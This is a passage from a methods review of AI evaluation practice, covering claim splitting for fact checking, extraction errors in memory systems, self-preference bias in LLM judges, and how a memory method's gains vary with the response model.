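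Leaving claims whole causes a different error. If the evidence supports two parts of a three-part claim and contradicts the third, a model that judges the whole claim at once may call it supported. But CREDENCE, which splits claims, takes the majority verdict on the pieces, so it would also call this claim supported. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a stricter rule for individual sentences, counting a claim as supported only if every piece is supported. This makes the splitter more important, since one badly worded piece can cause a true claim to be judged unsupported.

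*Distill and Align* also trains its splitter, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, to produce claims that lead to correct verdicts. This method did best of those compared, but its balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, averaged only 71.4%. Guessing would give 50%. A benchmark that scores long texts this way therefore has to allow for many wrong verdicts, which either the splitter or the fact-checking model can cause.

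To separate the splitter's effect on the score from the verifier's, an evaluator has to change one at a time. *MedScore* (2025), which evaluates medical answers, passes the claims from every splitter to the same set of verification methods and finds that the choice of verification method also changes the score greatly. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) tests two splitter models, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, with three verifier models.

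### Facts that go into a memory

When an extractor writes the notes for a memory, its errors change the material the answer is based on. In the earlier example of the car bought in April, the extractor could distort the date by writing May, omit the purchase, or invent a fact, such as a garage that the user never mentioned.

*MemGuard* (2026) works backwards from a wrong answer to tell such errors apart. It first looks for a stored note that could have led to the answer. If it finds one, it determines whether the note has no basis in the conversation or is an overinterpretation of something the user wrote. If neither the stored notes nor the retrieved text explains the answer, it attributes the error to the response model.

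*MemTrace* (2026) examined errors in Mem0 and found patterns in the facts that its extractor missed. In one conversation, the assistant had given an ordered list of music venues in Portland, but the extractor returned nothing, so no later question about the list could succeed. The extractor also tended to keep the description of an event and drop its date. It would therefore lose more points on a benchmark with many questions about dates than on one about people's tastes, even if both needed the same number of facts.

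Chen and colleagues measured such errors in several memory systems with HaluMem, which has a reference list of about 15,000 facts that the systems should record. They also planted false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. These are results for the shorter of its two sets of conversations:

| Memory system | Notes written | Reference facts recorded | Accuracy of notes | False details ignored | Questions answered correctly |
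|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 71,793 | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 67.2% |
| Mem0 | 16,291 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 22,551 | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 17,081 | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 35.3% |

MemOS recorded the most facts but still missed about a quarter of them, and the other three systems each missed more than half. MemOS did best partly because it wrote the most, and it also stored more than half of the planted false details. Memobase ignored most of the false details, but a system that stored nothing would ignore all of them, so the share of facts recorded and the share of false details ignored need to be reported together.

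The accuracy column is harder to interpret. Mem0's notes averaged 86% accuracy when they corresponded to a fact on the reference list, and the published counts imply only about 14% for the rest. Many of the rest may be invented, but some may be true, trivial details that the list left out and the grader marked down.

The longer set adds stretches of irrelevant conversation, which hurt the memory systems in different ways. Mem0 recorded only 3.2% of the reference facts. MemOS recorded 81.9%, more than before, but the accuracy of its notes fell to 43.8%. These figures compare whole memory systems, so they don't show how much the results would change if one system used a different extractor model. GPT-4o graded every stage and also answered the questions.

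*Ground Truth First* (2026) compared two note-writing procedures on 11 users whose scripted lives provided a complete list of true facts. A two-stage procedure recorded 84.5% of the facts correctly and made 4.0 errors per memory. A procedure that built a graph of facts in a single call recorded 74.6% correctly and made 8.5 errors per memory. The two-stage procedure used about 4.6 times as many tokens, so its advantage may come from the extra computation. The systems tended to fail questions about facts that the notes had wrong, but this could be because some facts are hard both to record and to answer questions about.

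### Tracing an error to the answer

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted known errors to observe their effects directly. They chose questions their system had answered correctly, then either removed the necessary fact from the notes or replaced it with a plausible wrong one. The system then processed the rest of the conversation and answered again.

Any edit can change later answers by chance, because every subsequent step receives slightly different text. The researchers therefore ran each test a second time with a harmless edit that only reordered the sentences in the same notes. For a given kind of error, the effect is

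excess failure rate = share of questions answered correctly after the harmless edit − share answered correctly after the planted error

Of the 267 answers that became wrong, 209 became right again when the researchers restored only the missing or altered fact. Another 55 changed by chance or also became wrong with the harmless edit, and the other 3 stayed wrong. An evaluator who skipped these checks would have overcounted the failures caused by the planted errors by about a quarter.

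Jiang and colleagues also traced the system's ordinary failures on Mem-Gallery, a set of questions about conversations with text and images. They found the source of 394 of the 467 failures by replacing each stage's output with a correct one and checking whether this fixed the answer. Writing the notes caused 18% of these 394 failures, updating them 10%, searching them 34% and answering 38%. A better extractor would therefore have prevented fewer than a third of the 394, even counting the update step.

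### Swapping one extractor model for another

*Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) tested a direct swap. Its benchmark describes a month in the lives of 480 simulated people, using five records for each person: a long-term profile, a planner, a daily self-report, an objective log and data from devices. The records often disagree. For example, a planner tends to list more exercise than the person did.

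An extractor model reads each record and gives one answer, or none, to each question. A separate method then combines the five extracted answers into a final one. The extractor was GPT-5.4 in the main experiment and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the repeat. This role swap changed nothing else. Because the people are simulated, the researchers could also skip the extractor and take the answers directly from the underlying data.

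| Method for combining the records | No extractor | GPT-5.4 extracts | Gemini 3.1 Pro extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSNBF: learns each record's errors for different kinds of people | 82.3% | 80.3% | 79.6% |
| NBF: learns each record's errors | 82.1% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| SSB: uses the best single record for each question | 79.0% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| ABF: uses preset assumptions about each record's bias | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.4% |
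| Majority vote | 69.5% | 68.8% | 67.4% |

The methods' ranking stayed the same, but SSB lost 2.3 points, while the changes for the other methods in the table ranged from a loss of 1.3 to a gain of 0.4. SSB was more exposed to extraction errors because it relies on one record for each question. For example, suppose SSB answers a question about how often someone exercised from the device data, because they were the most reliable in training. If the extractor misreads those data, SSB gives the wrong answer or none. A method that uses all five records can still recover the right answer from the other four.

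Gemini's errors were also concentrated in certain question types. Its extraction accuracy was 12 to 21 points below GPT-5.4's on two of the 18 types and slightly higher on several others. It also left more answers blank. A method that learns how each record tends to err can partly compensate for such gaps, whereas SSB carries them into the final answer.

Swapping the extractor leaves the ranking stable but changes the size of a method's gain. DSNBF's gain over SSB is 3.1 points with GPT-5.4 as the extractor and 4.7 points with Gemini, about 50% more. Both figures are valid, but a paper that reported only the second would make the case for combining records look stronger.

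GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are also about equally capable on this benchmark, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of weak extractors. The researchers therefore replaced a random share of the correctly extracted answers with random ones. With 10% replaced, NBF scored 75.5% and DSNBF 74.8%, reversing the top two, and NBF's lead grew as the share increased. Random errors probably lower scores more than real ones do. GPT-5.4's extracted answers differed from the underlying data about 7% of the time, but this lowered DSNBF's score by only 2 points, compared with 7.5 points when 10% were replaced at random.

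### Reading stored outputs again

Lyu's comparison required no further training, and the scoring ran on a laptop once the replies had been generated. Any evaluator who keeps the full replies can do the same. Lyu recommends naming the extractor behind every score, reporting how often it finds an answer in the base model's replies, and scoring the same replies again with a second extractor. Reporting how often the extractor finds an answer can give an early warning, because if it finds few in the base model's replies, a large apparent gain could come from a change of format alone.

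The second extractor has to work differently from the first. The MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero extractors agree on a gain of 30.6 points because both look only for the last box, so comparing them would have revealed nothing. A program that reads only the box could be paired with a language model that reads the whole reply. When they disagree, a person can read the disputed replies, which may take less than an hour for a few dozen.

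This control takes more work when the extractor comes earlier in the pipeline. A second claim splitter produces new claims, and each of them needs checking. Wanner and colleagues used 120 GPU hours to split the biographies and another 450 to score the claims against Wikipedia. In a memory system, new notes can lead to new answers, so the evaluator has to keep the original conversations and rerun everything from the extraction step onwards. The personal-memory study combined the records with ordinary programs, so its only new model calls were the 1,920 in which Gemini extracted the answers.

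## Judges that favour their own model's text

An evaluator who has saved the answers can have a second judge mark them again, just as a second extractor can reread them. This is useful because many judges show self-preference, marking their own model's text too generously. The risk is obvious when the judge is related to a model in a ranking. It is easier to overlook in a test of a method, because the text the judge favours may come from the generator.

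Suppose a memory method uses notes written by GPT-4o, and the response model copies phrases from those notes into its answers. The baseline searches the raw conversation, so its answers contain no GPT-4o text. If GPT-4o is also the judge, only the method's answers have wording that resembles the judge's own.

In a hypothetical example, a method and a baseline each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The judge passes all the correct answers, plus 5 of the method's 20 wrong answers and 2 of the baseline's. The method therefore scores 85 and the baseline 82, and the 3-point difference comes entirely from the judge favouring familiar wording.

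### Do judges recognise their own text?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) give the best-known explanation in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model judge pairs of news summaries, one written by the judge and one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which the judge had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and all three models tended to prefer their own.

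The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised the models' accuracy above 90%. The better a trained version was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. This relationship was roughly linear and held even when the training and test articles came from different news sources.

Judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those of the trained versions, which suggests that the stronger preference did not come from training improving the summaries. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell on the same line. In another test, the researchers swapped the labels that named each summary's source. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary labelled as their own on one of the two datasets, but the swap had no clear effect on the other.

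Panickssery and colleagues caution that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it, because the text has the wording and layout that the judge's model tends to produce.

### When the judge's answers really are better

A strong model acting as a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Its self-win rate, the share of comparisons in which it chooses its own answer, is therefore not enough to measure bias.

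*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used several judges to compare the same pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, Llama chose Qwen's 50.0% of the time, and a panel of three other models chose Qwen's 54.5% of the time. Qwen seems to favour its own answers slightly when Llama is the baseline, but it underrated them by the panel's standard.

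Chen and colleagues use the panel's verdicts as "gold" judgments, a stand-in for true quality, and define

DBG score = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for the same answers

Qwen's score here is −2.2 points. A score that small is hard to interpret, because the gold judgments have errors too. On 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models, the panel gave the larger model a win rate of 66% and people gave it 63%, but the panel and the people agreed on only 74 of the pairs.

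A high DBG score can also come from poor judgment. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points when it compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, while the 14B version scored only 2.1. A judge that chose at random would give its own answers a 50% win rate, so if they deserved 10%, its DBG score would be 40 points even if it had no preference for its own text. The finding that larger models show less self-preference may therefore be partly due to their better judgment.

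In the same study, the DBG score of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in one shared style. This fits the idea that judges favour familiar style, but rewriting also makes the author harder to recognise, so the drop could also mean that judges favour text they recognise as their own.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another control uses only pairs of answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored each answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

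Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, seeing each pair in both orders. Only a choice that stayed the same in both orders counted. The self-preference score is

β = share of pairs in which the judge chooses its own answer both times − share of other models' pairs in which it chooses a given answer both times

These are five of the results, from an April 2026 study that found bias in both directions:

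| Judge | Chooses its own answer both times | Chooses a given answer by another model both times | β, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. However, seven of the 20 were poor judges that chose a clearly better answer less than 80% of the time, and four of those did little better than chance. Among the 13 more reliable judges, six favoured their own answers, five favoured other models' answers and two were neutral. Capable judges are therefore often biased for or against their own answers, and an evaluator can't assume which.

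The baseline corrects for judges that change their choice when the order of the answers changes, but not for judges' preferences for certain kinds of answer. In a pair of answers by two other models, either one can be the "given" answer, so by symmetry the baseline is on average half the share of pairs that the judge decides consistently. If LongCat writes long, well-organised answers and every judge prefers such answers, LongCat's β will be high even though its preferences are the same as the other judges'.

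A negative β is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the judge chose the other model's answer or that it changed its choice with the order of the answers more often when its own answer was in the pair. The definition of equal quality depends on GPT-5 and Gemini. If both undervalue a model's answers, that model will seem biased when it rates its own answers correctly. Human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

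### Comparing a judge with unrelated judges

An evaluator can check whether a judge's choices are unusual by comparing them with those of judges from other model families. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) does this with 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. People chose the better response, or called a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve models then judged the same pairs.

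Let P(J, G) be judge J's rate of preference for responses by model G, P(H, G) the rate for people, and P(C, G) the rate for a control judge C. There are six control judges, none from the families of the judges under study. The November 2026 paper defines its measure in words, which amount to

self-preference of J for G = [P(J, G) − P(H, G)] − average over control judges of [P(C, G) − P(H, G)]

Suppose people prefer G's responses 50% of the time, the control judges 55% and J 62%. J exceeds the human rate by 12 points and the controls exceed it by 5, so J's self-preference is 7 points. Subtracting the controls' excess removes a bias that J shares with them, such as one towards long responses.

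But 62 minus 55 is also 7, because the human rate cancels out of the formula when all the judges assess the same comparisons. In practice it cancels only approximately, since some judges give no valid verdict on some pairs. The measure therefore mainly shows how J differs from other language models, and it can't detect a preference for G that all the models share.

The study covers 12 pairings of a judge with a response model from the same family, including two in which they are the same model. Here are half of them:

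| Judge | Model that wrote the responses | Self-preference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | −3.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 |

Nine of the 12 pairings showed self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points. Across all 12, self-preference averaged 5.7 points in verdicts on overall quality and 5.3 in verdicts on naturalness. For safety, where people called 95% of the pairs a tie, the average was 1.7 points.

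Llama 3.3 70B disfavours its own answers both here and in the study by Yang and colleagues. The evidence on Claude is less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 favours responses from related models here, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative β of all 20 models. The studies used different model versions, tasks and measures, so a result for one judge may not apply to its successor or to another benchmark.

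### Does a precise marking scheme help?

Many benchmarks now give the judge a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria, instead of asking which answer is better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether this prevents self-preference. They began with criteria that a program can check, so the correct verdicts were known. For each of 12 judges, they calculated

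ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The calculation leaves out the judge's relatives, whose text it might also favour.

On IFEval, which has simple criteria such as "no commas", the ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges, but the difference from 1 was statistically clear for only two. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judge had to say whether a program would pass each of its tests. The ratio there was clearly above 1 for eight judges. It was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

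GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a ratio of 20 can come from very few errors on other models' programs. GPT-5's failed programs might also be harder to judge, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges marked them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still about 7 to 15 in the three harder groups, but it was zero in the easiest.

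This control doesn't rule out repeated mistakes. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the program, it may well misread the problem in the same way when it judges the program. That would inflate its score even without any preference for familiar style, and hiding the author's name or rewriting the text would not prevent it.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, the judge must often assess qualities such as tone. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than a panel of five judges did, after an adjustment for how generous each judge was overall. Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 points more. But both Llama 4 judges were less likely to pass their own failures than those of unrelated models. The panel includes a model from each family in the study, so it may share some of the bias and make these differences look smaller.

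Self-preference seems to be much weaker when the judge has a short reference answer. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested this with about 4,200 questions from four reading-comprehension datasets. They counted a case of self-preference when a model marked its own answer correct and all six other judges marked it wrong. Among answers that did not match the reference word for word, this happened 5.8% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and less than 0.7% for the other three models tested.

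Ho and colleagues conclude that there is no self-preference bias in this setting. Their count could miss some, however, because the six other judges include the model's relatives. A wrong answer that both Llama 3.1 8B and its larger sibling passed would not count. They also don't report how often each judge was the only one to pass another model's wrong answer, so Llama 3.1 8B's 5.8% could reflect self-preference or general leniency. All the models were open-weight and from 2024 or earlier.

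Memory questions and LiveCodeBench problems both have objective answers, but a judge with a reference answer only has to compare "April" with "April", while a judge of untested code has to work out the answer itself. A memory benchmark with short reference answers therefore carries less risk of self-preference than one in which a judge rates whole replies for helpfulness.

### Preference leakage

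A judge can also favour the output of models trained on synthetic data that the judge generated, according to Pombal and colleagues' summary of a 2025 paper by Li, Sun and colleagues. The paper is named after this bias, **preference leakage**, which can also arise when the judge and the model that generated the data belong to the same family or when one descends from the other.

For example, a team might train a small open model to write memory notes by imitating thousands of notes written by GPT-5. If GPT-5 then judges the final answers, the small model may have passed on wording that GPT-5 favours to those answers. The generator and the judge come from different companies, so a rule against using the same model in both roles would not catch the problem. Comparing the results with a baseline would not remove it either, because the baseline contains none of the small model's text.

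Chen and colleagues later found some indirect support for this mechanism. When they trained two different types of model on the same dataset, self-preference fell in both. A likely reason is that the models' answers became more alike, so each judge had less of its own style to favour. The result shows that training data can change self-preference, but it doesn't show how much a judge favours a third model that learned from that judge.

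*PRIMEAPE* shows that model family poorly predicts which models a judge will favour. GPT-4o mini favoured its own responses by 10 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7. Apart from two very similar Llama models, judges from the same family agreed with each other barely more than judges from different families.

Companies rarely disclose all their training data, so a judge chosen as an unrelated control may have been trained on output from the model it is judging. It would then share some of the bias, and subtracting its preference would make the measured self-preference too small.

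### Swapping the judge

Most benchmark builders don't have human labels for every answer, but they can swap the judge and see what changes. Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) did this in *ProactBench*, which tests whether models offer useful help that the user has not requested. In the hardest part, called Recovery, the user signals that the task is finished, and a good reply adds something specific. For example, if the user is about to load a car for an event, the reply might suggest that the items needed first go in last.

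GPT-5.4 planned the conversations, wrote the marking criteria and judged the replies, and the closely related GPT-5.5 had the highest Recovery score. To check for favouritism, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 also judged seven models' replies in 50 of the 198 conversations.

| Judge | GPT-5.5's lead over the next model on Recovery (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.0 |

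GPT-5.5 came first with all three judges, so its lead on Recovery is fairly robust, but the size of that lead is not. Harfi and colleagues treat the smaller margins as more conservative. The overall rankings, which combine all parts of the test, were less stable. The correlation between two judges' rankings was as low as 0.64, which with seven models means at least one model moved by two places or more.

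The swap could have missed a bias in the criteria, because all three judges used criteria written by GPT-5.4. If those criteria reward the kind of help that OpenAI's models tend to offer, GPT-5.5 would benefit whichever model applied them. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 may have introduced a bias in the other direction by favouring their own replies, since both were among the seven models. The 50 conversations contain only about 48 Recovery replies, so a 5-point lead amounts to two or three extra passes.

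In a separate sample, GPT-5.4 gave the same mark as the majority of human raters on 29 of 45 replies. This is a check on its general accuracy, but the sample is too small to show whether its errors favoured GPT-5.5.

*WebCraftBench* compared its rankings of 17 models under different judges, and 130 of the 136 pairs of models stayed in the same order. This is strong evidence that most of the ranking does not depend on the judge, but it is a weak test for self-preference because each model appears in only 16 pairs. If all six reversed pairs involved the judge's own model, that model could have moved six places while 96% of the pairs stayed in order. Listing the reversed pairs would show whether this happened.

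### Panels, prompts and leaving one judge out

Many evaluators use a panel of judges from different companies. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges, one from each model family. The panel had less self-preference than its members and was at least as accurate, but some bias remained. Including accurate judges helped more than including many families. In *PRIMEAPE*, a majority vote of the five best judges agreed with people slightly less than the best single judge did, and larger panels did worse.

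*AlienBench* also removed each judge in turn and recalculated the ranks. If a model drops in rank when its own judge is removed, self-preference is a likely cause, but the new ranks showed no sign of it.

Ranks can hide a fairly large bias, though. Suppose one judge in a panel of five gives its own model 10 extra points. That raises the model's average by 2 points, so removing the judge lowers the model's rank only if a rival is less than 2 points behind. Comparing the judges' scores before averaging them would reveal the full 10 points. Leaving out one judge also can't reveal a preference that the remaining judges share, for instance because they were trained on the same model's text.

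Changing the judge's instructions can also reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues asked four strongly biased judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, but the reduction was 69.9% for LongCat and much smaller for the others. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

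None of these checks directly measures how much a method gains when its generator and judge are the same model. For that, an evaluator can use a crossed design, with each of two models as generator and as judge. These are invented results for a memory method:

| Invented method gain (points) | Model A judges | Model B judges |
|---|---|---|
| Model A writes the notes | 7 | 4 |
| Model B writes the notes | 3 | 6 |

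The gain averages 6.5 points when the generator and judge match and 3.5 when they don't, so the same-model advantage is 3 points. A paper that used one model for both jobs would report a gain of 6 or 7 points, and repeating the test with the other model in both jobs would seem to confirm it. The full grid needs only two sets of notes and answers, because both judges can mark the same saved answers.

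## Reporting a method's gain under several response models

A new judge can mark saved answers, but a new response model has to write its own. It can still write them from saved notes or search results, so it is often cheap to find out whether a method's gain depends on the model that answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every method up to the point where the response model takes over, and save the text each method supplies. This freezes the intermediate content.
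2. Replace the response model, and keep the prompts, extractor and judge as they were.
3. Have the new model answer every question from the saved text, both for the method under test and for every baseline.
4. Subtract the baseline's score from the method's score separately for each response model, and publish all the gains.

Evaluators can't skip the baselines, because a new model may raise their scores as much as the method's.

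They also have to decide how much of the memory pipeline to freeze. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), which tests assistants that look up information in digital models of buildings, froze the stored memories but let the answering model search them. Mem0 scored highest with Grok-4.3 as that model, but a plain file memory scored highest with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers attributed this to Gemini making several times as many searches. If they had frozen the search results too, Gemini could not have searched more, and the ranking might not have changed. Freezing only the stored memories tests how well a method serves a model that searches for itself. If the search results are also frozen, the benchmark tests how well the method selects text.

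### Splitting the score into parts

Write S(m, r) for the score of method m when response model r answers and every other role stays fixed. The score has four parts:

S(m, r) = μ + a(m) + b(r) + c(m, r)

Here μ is the average over all the methods and response models in the test. The method effect, a(m), is method m's average minus μ, and the model effect, b(r), is response model r's average minus μ. The remainder, c(m, r), is the **method-by-model interaction**.

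For a baseline B with the same response model,

gain with r = S(m, r) − S(B, r) = [a(m) − a(B)] + [c(m, r) − c(B, r)]

Both scores contain μ and b(r), so these terms cancel in the difference. A strong response model therefore can't increase a method's gain just by being strong. If the interaction were zero, the gain would be the same with every response model, and testing one would be enough.

*Mnemis* (2026) reports that both its memory system and the baselines improved when GPT-4.1-mini replaced GPT-4o-mini, and it attributes the improvement to the stronger model. That is correct for the part of the improvement that all the methods share, which is the model effect. If one method improved more than another, the difference is an interaction between method and model.

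*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, similarly distinguishes effects that shift all scores up or down from effects that change their order. The model effect shifts every method's score by the same amount, so only the interaction between method and model can change which method comes first.

An estimate of c(m, r) from a single run also includes random variation, which cannot be separated from c(m, r) without repeated runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes the same problem for scores that depend on a system, a test item and a judge, so it uses three runs.

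Real interactions between method and model can be large. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) compared three memory systems with several language models. Mem0 raised GPT-5.5's average progress score from 0.178 to 0.343, but none of the three systems reliably helped Gemini 3.5 Flash. The interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.0018) and accounted for about 10% of the variation that remained after removing the average effects of the memory systems, models and tasks. Reporting only an average gain across models would have hidden the lack of a reliable benefit for Gemini.

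### MEME with a second answering model

*MEME* retests its six memory systems with Claude Sonnet 4 instead of GPT-4.1-mini as the answering model. GPT-4.1-mini still does any language-model work inside the memory systems. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over six kinds of question.

| System | GPT-4.1-mini answers | Claude Sonnet 4 answers | Lead over embedding search, GPT-4.1-mini | Lead over embedding search, Sonnet 4 |
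|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-flat (a model edits one text file) | 0.42 | 0.46 | +0.09 | +0.22 |
| Embedding search (finds passages with similar meaning) | 0.33 | 0.24 | | |
| Mem0 (a model extracts separate facts) | 0.28 | 0.25 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Graphiti (a model builds a graph of facts) | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.30 | −0.21 |

MD-flat leads embedding search by 0.09 with GPT-4.1-mini and by 0.22 with Sonnet 4, an average of 0.155. The interaction between method and response model accounts for the 0.065 difference between each lead and the average. Embedding search and Mem0 also swap ranks between the two models.

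The table leaves out the sixth system, Karpathy Wiki, which scored 0.10 both times. It writes its answers inside its own search loop, so it never used the new answering model. A reader could easily mistake the identical scores for evidence that the result holds across models.

Given only the relevant facts, Sonnet 4 scored 0.87 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.70, so Sonnet 4 is not a weaker answering model in general. But embedding search and BM25 both did worse with Sonnet 4 than with GPT-4.1-mini.

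Most of embedding search's drop comes from one task, exact recall, in which the answer must reproduce a stored text word for word and a program checks the match. Embedding search fell from 0.96 to 0.43, while MD-flat fell only from 0.94 to 0.90. This task accounts for about two thirds of the growth in MD-flat's lead. Sonnet 4 got every exact-recall question right when given only the relevant facts, so it can copy accurately, but something about the longer search results made it less exact.

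Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. In another experiment, GPT-4.1-mini answered from the saved search results of 20 episodes, using a prompt to reason before giving its final answer. Exact recall for embedding search fell from 0.95 to 0.55, nearly as much as when the model changed. Part of MD-flat's larger lead may therefore reflect how well the prompt suits each answering model rather than how well MD-flat stores facts.

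Exact recall also explains why Mem0 overtook embedding search. On the other five tasks, the two systems tie at 0.20 with GPT-4.1-mini, and embedding search leads by 0.20 to 0.17 with Sonnet 4. Mem0's overall lead of 0.01 is best read as a tie, because its overall score had a standard deviation of 0.02 when the researchers ran it five times on ten episodes.

With both answering models, MD-flat comes first, Graphiti comes last, and every system fails at working out the consequences of a change. For example, a user says they will take the subway to work if they move house, then moves, and later asks how they get to work. Average accuracy on such questions was 0.03 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.02 with Sonnet 4. Embedding search beats Mem0 with only one of the two models, and the size of MD-flat's lead depends on which model is used.

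### What each design can separate

The test with Sonnet 4 changes only the answering model. It shows how the gains depend on that model, but only when GPT-4.1-mini writes the notes.

A separate experiment in *MEME* shows how much that restriction matters. On 20 episodes, the researchers kept Sonnet 4 as the answering model and changed the model inside the memory systems. MD-flat led Mem0 by 0.19 with GPT-4.1-mini, but Mem0 led by 0.17 with GPT-5. GPT-5 tended to shorten the file and erase earlier entries, and in one episode it replaced 32 entries with four new ones. In three more runs with GPT-5, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering, Mem0's average lead was only 0.03. MD-flat's first place therefore holds across two answering models but can change with the model that writes the notes.

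A coupled design changes both roles at once. *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system called xMemory on two sets of questions, using Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5 nano in turn to both build the memory and answer from it. xMemory had the highest average F1 (word overlap with the reference answer) in all six comparisons, 1.8 to 4.4 points above Nemori, the strongest baseline.

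The other baselines changed order depending on the model. On LoCoMo, a simple search through the raw messages beat a system called MemoryOS by 2.7 points with Qwen3-8B and 0.6 with Llama, but lost to it by 7.6 with GPT-5 nano. MemoryOS has a language model update its memory, so the two smaller models may have written poor notes or struggled to use good ones. We can't distinguish the two in a coupled design. xMemory measures the answering model's uncertainty to decide how much text to retrieve. GPT-5 nano does not provide the necessary probabilities, so Hu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for that step in the GPT-5 nano runs.

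Every score also includes any same-model advantage, so the results are weaker evidence that xMemory's notes would help a different reader.

Piehl and Ye (2026), in *MemFit*, repeated their baselines under several models too. MemFit stores each message unchanged, and a language model writes only short summaries that help the search. Its lead over two baselines on LoCoMo varied very differently:

| Model | Lead over SimpleMem (F1) | Lead over plain search (F1) | Lead over plain search (judge's accuracy) |
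|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.0 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.7 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.4 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | not tested | 3.4 | 7.7 |

Switching from GPT-4.1-mini to Gemma 3 27B lowered MemFit's F1 by 4.8 points and SimpleMem's by 14.3. Piehl and Ye conclude that changing the response model affects MemFit far less. But SimpleMem uses a language model to compress the conversation into notes, so if Gemma also wrote those notes, SimpleMem had both worse notes and a different response model.

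The comparison with plain search comes closer to changing only the response model. Plain search uses the same stored messages and no model-written text. Removing MemFit's summaries lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points with the three readers tested, so the model that writes them can't explain much of the gain. MemFit beats plain search with all five models on both measures. Which model benefits most depends on the measure, since GPT-4o gains the most in F1 but nearly the least in judged accuracy.

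### New readers for frozen evidence

*Contract Memory Compiler* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) held even more of the pipeline fixed. Its method searches for the facts needed to answer a question when some of those facts have changed. Suppose a weekly meeting moves from Room A to Room B, and a user asks which floor it is on. The method first finds that the meeting is now in Room B, then looks up the record of Room B's floor. The baseline, a keyword search over the same extracted facts, can easily miss that record because "Room B" does not appear in the question.

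The researchers extracted the facts once and saved the records that each method selected for every question. They then gave the same records to three readers. These are the results for questions that require several linked facts:

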